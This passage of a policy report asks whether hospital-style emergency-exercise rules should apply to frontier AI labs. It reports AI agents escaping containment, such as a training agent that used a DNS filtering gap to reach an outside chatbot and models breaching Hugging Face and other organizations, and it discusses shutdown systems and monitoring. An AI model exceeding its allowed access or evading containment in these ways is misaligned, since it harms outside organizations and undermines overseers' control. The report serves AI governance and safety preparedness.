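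OpenAI appears to have dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Company leaders accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee supervises them.

Drills are also missing from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's May 2026 explanation of how it meets its obligations under California's law and the EU code. OpenAI writes that it has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging an incident's severity, notifying the right teams, containing the problem and reporting it to authorities. It promises to reassess the framework at least every 12 months. After an incident, it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". The hospital rule is stricter, requiring an analysis every time a hospital activates its emergency plan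 in a real event.

The omission matters legally because this document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it contained the 2023 promise of a yearly drill, California could enforce that promise.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi in October 2026 that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. The statement does not cover how often OpenAI holds these exercises, whether senior leaders attend, or what it has changed as a result.

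Some of the industry's rehearsals may have little to do with stopping an emergency. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been preparing for the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They consider worst-case scenarios, but their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

### The shutdown that failed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes an automated system that monitors what the company's models do. For the most serious alerts, which indicate a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A month later, the company missed a similar deadline.

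On September 20, an agent was doing a training task that involved searching for information. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The agent used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

| Approximate time after the first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
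| 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| 42 minutes | The August deadline for pausing passes, if it applied to this alert |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff stop the training run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. The monitoring worked well, and someone responded within three minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to go from knowing about the problem to stopping it. If the alert had the highest priority, they were about two hours late.

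A drill might have exposed the fault. OpenAI could have started a harmless training run, sent a false alert, and timed how long the run took to stop. If the automatic shutdown failed, the drill would also have shown whether the person on duty knew how to stop the run by hand and felt free to interrupt an expensive experiment. The company may have held such a drill, but if so, the drill did not catch this fault.

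OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 日本時事新聞 reports. The halt also covered running those models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. It required further attempts to break its own defenses before restarting, and decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

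This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. These real interruptions gave staff some practice at stopping work and restarting it safely. But OpenAI had days to plan how to restart, and it would have only minutes to act if an agent were attacking a power company.

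### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works through the shared computing infrastructure, so it does not depend on researchers including a stop function in each program. Control Room is also designed to stop the models' output if it breaks down. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

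The speed matters because some jobs use thousands of agents. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions in 35 seconds and 90 million in two and a half hours.

But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. In September, a person knew about the problem three minutes after the alert, but the run continued for hours. OpenAI now also has monitors that stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. A realistic exercise would measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the last action by any agent, and would include a case in which the automatic stop fails again.

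Control Room also covers only research. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its employees use new models for everyday work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Stopping a model after its release to customers can be much harder because, as Stan notes, large models run in data centers around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails. The developer may not control all of those data centers.

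OpenAI continually tests its containment. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the barriers around research jobs, and the company fixes the weaknesses they find. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in this kind of automated testing. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the testing as part of the company's normal defenses.

Such tests have an advantage over a hospital's two exercises a year, since any software update can open a new gap in the network. In hospital terms, they are closest to a drill. They show whether the barriers hold, but they do not give managers practice in deciding whether to pause a training run that costs millions of dollars, or in calling a company whose systems an agent has just entered.

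OpenAI now promises to learn from real failures more consistently than its May framework required. It will investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for raising such problems internally.

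The July breach also received more outside scrutiny than most hospital emergencies do. OpenAI investigated it with the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. But disclosure has sometimes been slow. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, and that the authorities didn't learn of it until September.

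### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has made the most explicit promise to hold exercises. In the October 2024 version of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to develop procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and responding to serious weaknesses in released models. It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

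That covers theft and misuse directly, and practicing a pause in training could help if a model escaped control. The policy did not commit Anthropic to a set number of exercises or to publishing their results. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the sentence is weak evidence of what the company does now. Anthropic declined to comment when Curi asked about its scenario planning. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, so the company has good reason to rehearse a loss of control.

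Since 2006, Google has run emergency exercises called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), though they were not designed for frontier AI. Staff deliberately cause failures in the company's systems and see how well people and machines recover. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the program, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) as a yearly, company-wide event lasting several days. Google DeepMind could use the same approach to practice withdrawing a dangerous model, but its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, does not promise such an exercise. The framework concentrates on measuring models' abilities and matching safeguards to them.

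Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework describes "threat modelling exercises" that bring together experts to work out how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe. The exercises help Meta decide which abilities to test for before release. In these exercises, staff do not practice responding to a catastrophe.

In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI said it would respond to an imminent threat of serious harm by notifying law enforcement, cutting off the users involved and, if necessary, temporarily shutting down the whole system until it had a narrower solution. It would review the event afterwards. The outline is sensible, but the framework does not commit xAI to rehearsing the plan. A rehearsal might reveal, for example, that shutting down the system would also disable a customer's emergency phone line.

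### Exercises run by governments and outside groups

The best-documented government exercises for AI companies took place in 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first that June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI specialists from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, spent four hours discussing how they would respond to a cyberattack on AI systems. In September, Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco about an attack on AI in the financial sector.

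Both were tabletop exercises about cybersecurity that mainly tested how companies and agencies would share information. Sharing information would be useful after the theft of a model, when a company might need help from the FBI and its competitors might need a warning. The scenarios did not center on a model escaping its developer's control.

CISA used the lessons to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it published in January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can give CISA about an attack, how CISA will use it and what legal protections apply. All of this is voluntary. CISA did not publish an evaluation of each participant, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI, for instance, performed well or what it corrected afterwards.

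In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's existing cyber incident plans and to the standards that incident response teams follow. It did not tell AI developers to hold exercises.

Outside groups have rehearsed more extreme events. In 2025 the research organization RAND published lessons from *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises in which players acted as senior US officials. In one scenario, they had to respond to a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether people or a rogue AI were responsible. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario forecasting rapid AI progress, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Exercises like these can show that officials disagree about when to order a shutdown, but they do not test whether a particular company could carry out the order.

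## Could the hospital requirement be applied to frontier AI companies?

A government could apply most of the hospital requirement to frontier AI companies. Like hospitals, they can assess their risks, rehearse emergencies, analyze what went wrong and revise their plans. But the government would need a substitute for Medicare payment and would have to find partners for exercises about emergencies that could spread worldwide. It should also change the exemption for real emergencies, which could have let OpenAI skip its main exercise soon after its automatic shutdown failed.

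*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that the US government learn from counterterrorism, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity, where it also prepares for urgent threats without knowing their details or likelihood. The paper is about the government's own readiness. The comparison with CMS's hospital rule is this report's own.

### What would replace Medicare money?

CMS can set conditions because most hospitals would struggle to survive without Medicare. Frontier AI companies sell mainly to businesses and the public, so no single government program has the same hold over them. Governments have at least four alternatives:

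| Source of power | How it could lead to exercises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Agencies buy AI only from companies that hold exercises | A company can give up its government contracts |
| Licenses | A company must hold an exercise before it releases a model | Some emergencies happen before release |
| Liability | Courts treat a failure to rehearse as evidence of negligence | Courts act after the harm, which may exceed what the company can pay |
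| Market access | Every large developer that does business in a state or country must hold exercises | A company can withhold its products there |

The US government already uses something close to licensing. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. With that much influence, the administration could start asking companies for proof of an exercise right away, but it could also drop the request at any time because no statute sets out what a company must do to win approval.

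A license to release a model would also come too late for some emergencies. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so OpenAI might never have applied for a license. The agent that reached an outside chatbot in September was still in training.

A law that covers every large developer in a market looks more practical. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and any of them could add an exercise clause. Congress could also include one in a federal law. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block dangerous releases. Anthropic's proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research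 and development. An exercise clause with similar thresholds would exempt small start-ups.

The clause could also go in the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, describes a version of the bill with independent audits, incident reports and an emergency authority. Auditors who already visit a company could ask about its exercises.

The Medicare model has no penalty between a mild citation and a ruinous loss of payment, and lawmakers should use fines to avoid that gap for AI companies. Suppose a main exercise takes 100 employees a full eight-hour day, planning and analysis take another 400 hours, and each hour costs the company $300. The exercise would cost $360,000. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, would make skipping the exercise more expensive than holding it, provided that the company expected the state to find out.

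CMS writes one rule for more than 70,000 providers, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs. A regulator could therefore get to know each lab and adapt the exercise to its systems. It would probably have to, because the labs differ: Google, for example, has run company-wide disaster exercises since 2006 and owns its data centers, while some competitors rent much of their computing power. But the regulator could learn little from comparing so few labs. If two of the five did badly, it would be hard to tell whether they were careless or had harder scenarios.

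### Planning for emergencies without a history

A hospital in Florida can base its risk assessment on decades of hurricanes. AI companies have a much shorter record of incidents, and none of those incidents has yet been the kind of catastrophe that most worries lawmakers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for, and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

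The missing threshold would cause practical problems, because a hospital's exemption from its next main exercise depends on whether it has activated its emergency plan. A flooded ward is easy to recognize as an emergency, but an agent that sends odd requests to a chatbot might have a bug or might be starting to escape. An AI company would need a written rule for when to activate its plan, such as after any confirmed contact between an isolated training run and the internet.

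Exercises could help set that trigger. In ten minutes, a facilitator could describe the odd requests to ten managers and ask each to write down whether the company has an emergency. If four write "no", the company has learned that its managers disagree about what counts as an emergency.

CMS's all-hazards approach focuses on abilities that are useful in many emergencies, so it suits unfamiliar risks well. An AI company could practice noticing a problem, deciding who is in charge, shutting down computers, closing accounts and warning outsiders. It would need most of these abilities whether a thief, a customer or a model caused the problem.

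Exercises can't prepare a company for every loss of control, though. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates catastrophes in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. Rehearsing a shutdown would not help with the second kind, and Gruetzemacher instead recommends investing beforehand to restrict the systems that an AI could attack. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. A company could use those degrees to make its exercises harder each year, as FEMA advises, starting with one agent that gets online and working up to thousands that resist shutdown.

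The contents of a hospital's emergency plan transfer easily to an AI company. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plan to cover "delegations of authority and succession plans", so that a hospital can still make decisions when its chief executive is away. An AI company likewise needs to know who may stop an expensive training run on a holiday weekend, and who decides if that person can't be reached.

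The risk assessment would have to include models that are never released. OpenAI applies the risk processes in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. A hospital-style assessment with the same limits could miss the research environment, where both the July and September escapes began.

### Choosing a scenario and rehearsing it safely

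AI companies would be as tempted as hospitals to pick easy scenarios. Curi reported that executives preparing for an AI disaster were concentrating on the political reaction. Unless the rule required harder scenarios, a company might be able to count a discussion of how to brief Congress as an exercise.

A company could use different scenarios for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start to use a model for everyday work, OpenAI depends more on the model's own behavior and on automatic filters. After release, it also investigates suspicious customers. An exercise about a research job would not show whether staff could handle a model that started sending the company's Slack messages to a stranger.

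Realistic exercises can also be dangerous. A hospital volunteer might fall on the stairs, but an AI exercise with a real model could start the emergency that staff were practicing for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking abilities.

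Exercises should therefore use a harmless stand-in. A simple program could set off the same alerts as an escaped agent, or a person could decide what the imaginary model does next. Either approach would lose little realism if the purpose was to test the staff. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests, so an exercise would be a poor way to predict what a real model would do.

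### Who counts as the community?

A hospital's partners are mostly nearby and know that a flood would involve them, but an AI company may not know whom its emergency will affect. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face breach involved accounts at four services, and that agents used developer keys found online to get data from the Census Bureau. The bureau had no particular reason to hold emergency exercises with OpenAI beforehand.

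A company could instead choose partners based on what they would do in an emergency. It might invite a cloud provider that can switch off its computers, a federal agency that would coordinate the response, another developer that might face the same attack, and a business willing to act as the victim in the exercise. Health care coalitions offer a model for organizing such a group. A single coalition could serve all the frontier companies, write shared scenarios and keep an up-to-date contact list.

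Competitors may hesitate to join shared exercises for fear of antitrust claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development so that safeguards could catch up, and TechSpot reports that this has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Sharing a phone list is different from agreeing to slow down, but lawyers may still object. Congress could reassure them by stating that companies may hold exercises together and share what they learn.

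The government would also have to practice its part. Wasil and colleagues wrote that officials might need to halt the development of a dangerous system quickly. They suggested studying what this would require, such as knowing where the major data centers are and being able to shut one down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four sessions in which players recommended a US response to an AI crisis. A joint exercise could include a real company in a session like this. When the players ordered a shutdown, the company's engineers would have to show how long it took.

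CMS cannot make a county join a hospital's exercise. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring a named federal agency to take part, much as federal rules require states to join exercises at nuclear plants.

No national law could require every government that an AI emergency might affect to take part in exercises. China has begun to plan for such an emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). American companies would be reluctant to rehearse their response to the theft of a model with a country they suspect of wanting to steal it. But they could practice sending a warning abroad and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

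### A yearly cycle for models that change every month

Hospital buildings change slowly, so staff who rehearse an evacuation in April can usually still use the same stairs in October. But OpenAI's defenses changed repeatedly in the second half of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It later barred internet access during frontier training and built Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs. A shutdown procedure that staff practiced in January would have been out of date by the end of the year.

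An AI rule would therefore need to require drills after certain changes as well as on a fixed schedule. A company could repeat a short drill whenever it replaced its shutdown system or moved a much more capable model from research to staff use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar trigger for documentation, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include how long staff took to stop a job in the latest drill.

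Longer exercises could stay yearly because they test things that change less often. A new model does not change who has the authority to interrupt a product launch, or whether lawyers will let engineers warn a victim before the investigation is over. Large monthly exercises would also wear people out, and they would soon stop taking them seriously.

### Records, secrets and inspectors

The duty to analyze an exercise and revise the plan could apply to AI companies almost unchanged, but their records would be more sensitive than a hospital's. If a company reported that its staff took 40 minutes to notice someone copying a model's weights through a particular server, that information would be useful to a thief. Competitors might also learn about unannounced models.

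The company could give the regulator a full report and publish a short summary. The summary might include the type of scenario, the response times and the number of faults still uncorrected. Inspectors could read the most sensitive pages at the company's offices, so that the regulator did not hold a record of every developer's weaknesses. Smith and colleagues published their after-action report, which was easier because their players represented the government and had no company's defenses to protect.

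A regulator overseeing so few companies would not need to rely on documents alone. At the NRC's rate of 80 to 85 hours per exercise, watching one exercise a year at each of five companies would take at most 425 hours, about a fifth of a full-time job. Even if an AI exercise took ten times as long to inspect, two or three people could do the work.

Finding qualified inspectors would be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a proposed federal framework, argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The framework relies on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. An exercise rule would have the same weakness if companies could claim credit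 for an exercise whenever inspectors were too busy to attend.

Outside researchers could add expertise. According to KSL, METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This suggests that outsiders can find faults a company's own staff have missed, though it does not prove that they would run good exercises.

### The case for making exercises compulsory

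Somani and colleagues make the clearest recommendation for exercises. They urge AI developers to write well-defined procedures for escalating an incident and to hold regular training exercises to make sure they work. They suggest that governments consider a different measure, compulsory reporting of risks and incidents.

Supporters of a mandate therefore have to explain why companies would not rehearse enough by themselves. One reason is that people who work on AI safety tend to concentrate on prevention. Gruetzemacher argues that research on loss of control is almost entirely about preventing it, with little on how to respond if prevention fails. Companies can easily do the same, since a team that has spent months building a safeguard may not want to rehearse its failure.

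Another reason is competition. OpenAI wrote in August that its tougher security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that stops work for an exercise may worry that its rivals will use the day to get ahead, but a law would make those rivals hold exercises too. Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company who have no say in how carefully it rehearses, such as the customers of a bank that an escaped agent would otherwise have attacked.

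OpenAI's record supports this argument, because the company had removed its promise of yearly safety drills from its policy well before the automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It also wants lawmakers to agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, rather than wait for a perfect law. The paper does not propose compulsory exercises, but a short clause requiring them would fit this approach, because each year's results would give lawmakers evidence for the next revision.

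### The case against

Anthropic made one of the best arguments against detailed safety rules in July 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. In a letter to lawmakers, the company argued that developers were still learning which precautions worked, so the state might well require the wrong ones. It preferred to let companies experiment and hold them responsible for catastrophes they caused. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill, warning that it could give the public a false sense of security.

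Anthropic has since asked for mandatory safety tests, but its earlier objection still applies to exercises. A regulator could make companies spend years practicing their response to the theft of a model while the greater danger came from models that deceived their own developers. Engineers who took part would also have less time to strengthen their company's defenses.

Other experts have expressed more general doubts. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, argued that the uncertainty about AI catastrophes calls for "a nimble approach" that makes policymakers more aware and helps them respond quickly. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts were not very optimistic that the measures were feasible. They answered in January and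 February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and well before OpenAI's models escaped.

It may also be impossible to set a sensible pass mark. OpenAI doubts that companies can yet make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. The NRC can give a nuclear plant 15 minutes to declare an emergency because engineers understand how reactors fail, but nobody knows whether that would be soon enough to stop an AI agent.

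These objections are strong against a law that fixes scenarios and response times for the next decade, but weaker against a duty to rehearse, measure the response and correct what went wrong, since each company could still choose its own defenses. CNAS's argument also partly supports exercises, because people need practice to respond quickly. The risk that exercises become an empty ritual is harder to dismiss after the Louisiana evacuation, and it depends largely on who writes the scenario and who observes the exercise.

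### A clause copied from the hospital rule

A close copy of section 482.15(d)(2) might place these duties on a frontier AI developer:

1. The developer must test its emergency plan at least twice a year.
2. One test must be a full-scale exercise with outside organizations on which the plan depends. If no such exercise is accessible, the developer may hold a functional exercise by itself.
3. The other test may be a full-scale or functional exercise, a drill, or a tabletop exercise or workshop in which a facilitator leads a discussion of a prepared scenario.
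4. A developer that activates its plan in a real emergency may skip its next exercise under paragraph 2.
5. The developer must analyze its response to every exercise and emergency, keep records, and revise its plan as needed.

Suppose this clause had applied to OpenAI throughout 2026, with the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan as its emergency plan. In the table, the March and November exercises are invented and the other events are real.

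| Date | Event | Effect under the copied clause |
|---|---|---|
| March | Managers discuss the theft of a model in a tabletop exercise | Exercise of choice for 2026 |
| July 5 | OpenAI starts to respond to the incident that included the Hugging Face breach | Excuses the next main exercise if OpenAI activates its plan |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | None |
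| September 20 | An agent gets online, staff stop it, and OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | None if the July incident has already excused this year's main exercise |
| September 28 | OpenAI says it is delaying GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training | None |
| November | Main exercise falls due | Excused |

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra would not count as an emergency because it was a product decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A hospital that postponed opening a new ward over safety concerns would not get credit for an emergency either.

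### Would OpenAI's pause have excused its next exercise?

Under the copied clause, as under the hospital rule, OpenAI would have to activate its emergency plan and keep proof to be excused from its next main exercise. Pausing training alone would not have been enough. It is unclear whether OpenAI formally activated its plan in July or September. If it did so either time, it could have skipped the November exercise. After skipping it, the company's next main exercise would not be due until November 2027, assuming the previous one was held in November 2025.

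This would be a bad result, because OpenAI replaced important parts of its defenses after the September incident, and a main exercise in November would have been an obvious chance to see whether staff could use them together.

The exemption would also create a perverse incentive for AI companies because, unlike a hospital hit by a hurricane, they can cause their own emergencies by making mistakes. A developer that often lost control of its models could end up holding fewer main exercises than one that rarely did.

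Still, there is a reasonable case for some relief. Staff who have just handled two incidents have had real practice, and the people who would plan an exercise may be busy repairing the faults. A better clause would give the company credit for whatever the real emergency tested, let it delay testing the rest by a few months, and require it to retest anything that failed.

For OpenAI, the repeat test might have taken an afternoon, with a harmless job that staff had to stop by hand.

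### What if outsiders wrote the scenario and graded the result?

The copied clause would let OpenAI write its own scenario and judge its own performance. If government evaluators did both, most of the clause would have to change:

| | Copied clause | Clause with outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The company chooses it | Evaluators write it in secret, and one or two company engineers check that it cannot cause real harm |
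| Date | The company chooses it | Evaluators choose a day within an agreed three-month period |
| Standard | None | Response times from the company's own plan, which evaluators approve beforehand |
| Analysis | The company writes it | The company writes it, and evaluators compare it with their own notes |
| After a poor performance | The company revises its plan as needed | The company corrects the cause and repeats the failed part within 90 days |
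| After a real emergency | The company skips its next main exercise | Evaluators decide what counts, and the company tests again whatever failed |
| Results | The company keeps them on file | The regulator gets a full report and the public gets a summary |

The September incident shows how much difference this could make. Evaluators could use it as a scenario, with a harmless program in place of the agent, and hold OpenAI to its August deadline of pausing within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

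If the automatic stop failed again and staff were as slow as in September, OpenAI would miss the deadline by about two hours. Under the copied clause, it could comply by writing an honest account and revising its plan. Under the stricter clause, it would also have to repair the automatic stop and show within 90 days that its staff could meet the deadline.

Outside evaluators would need to know a company's systems well to write a convincing scenario, and everyone who shared that knowledge could be a source of leaks. The EU's bank tests keep the group of insiders small, which would also help here. Evaluators would also need a new scenario for each company, because AI researchers often change employers and would talk about the previous scenario.

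Grades could do harm if people read too much into them. If the public summary gave only a pass or a fail, managers would push for generous deadlines and politicians might treat a pass as proof that the company was safe. The regulator could reduce these risks by publishing the response times and fining only companies that hid a bad result or failed to correct the cause. A company that took three hours to stop an imaginary agent, admitted it and cut the time to ten minutes should not be fined.
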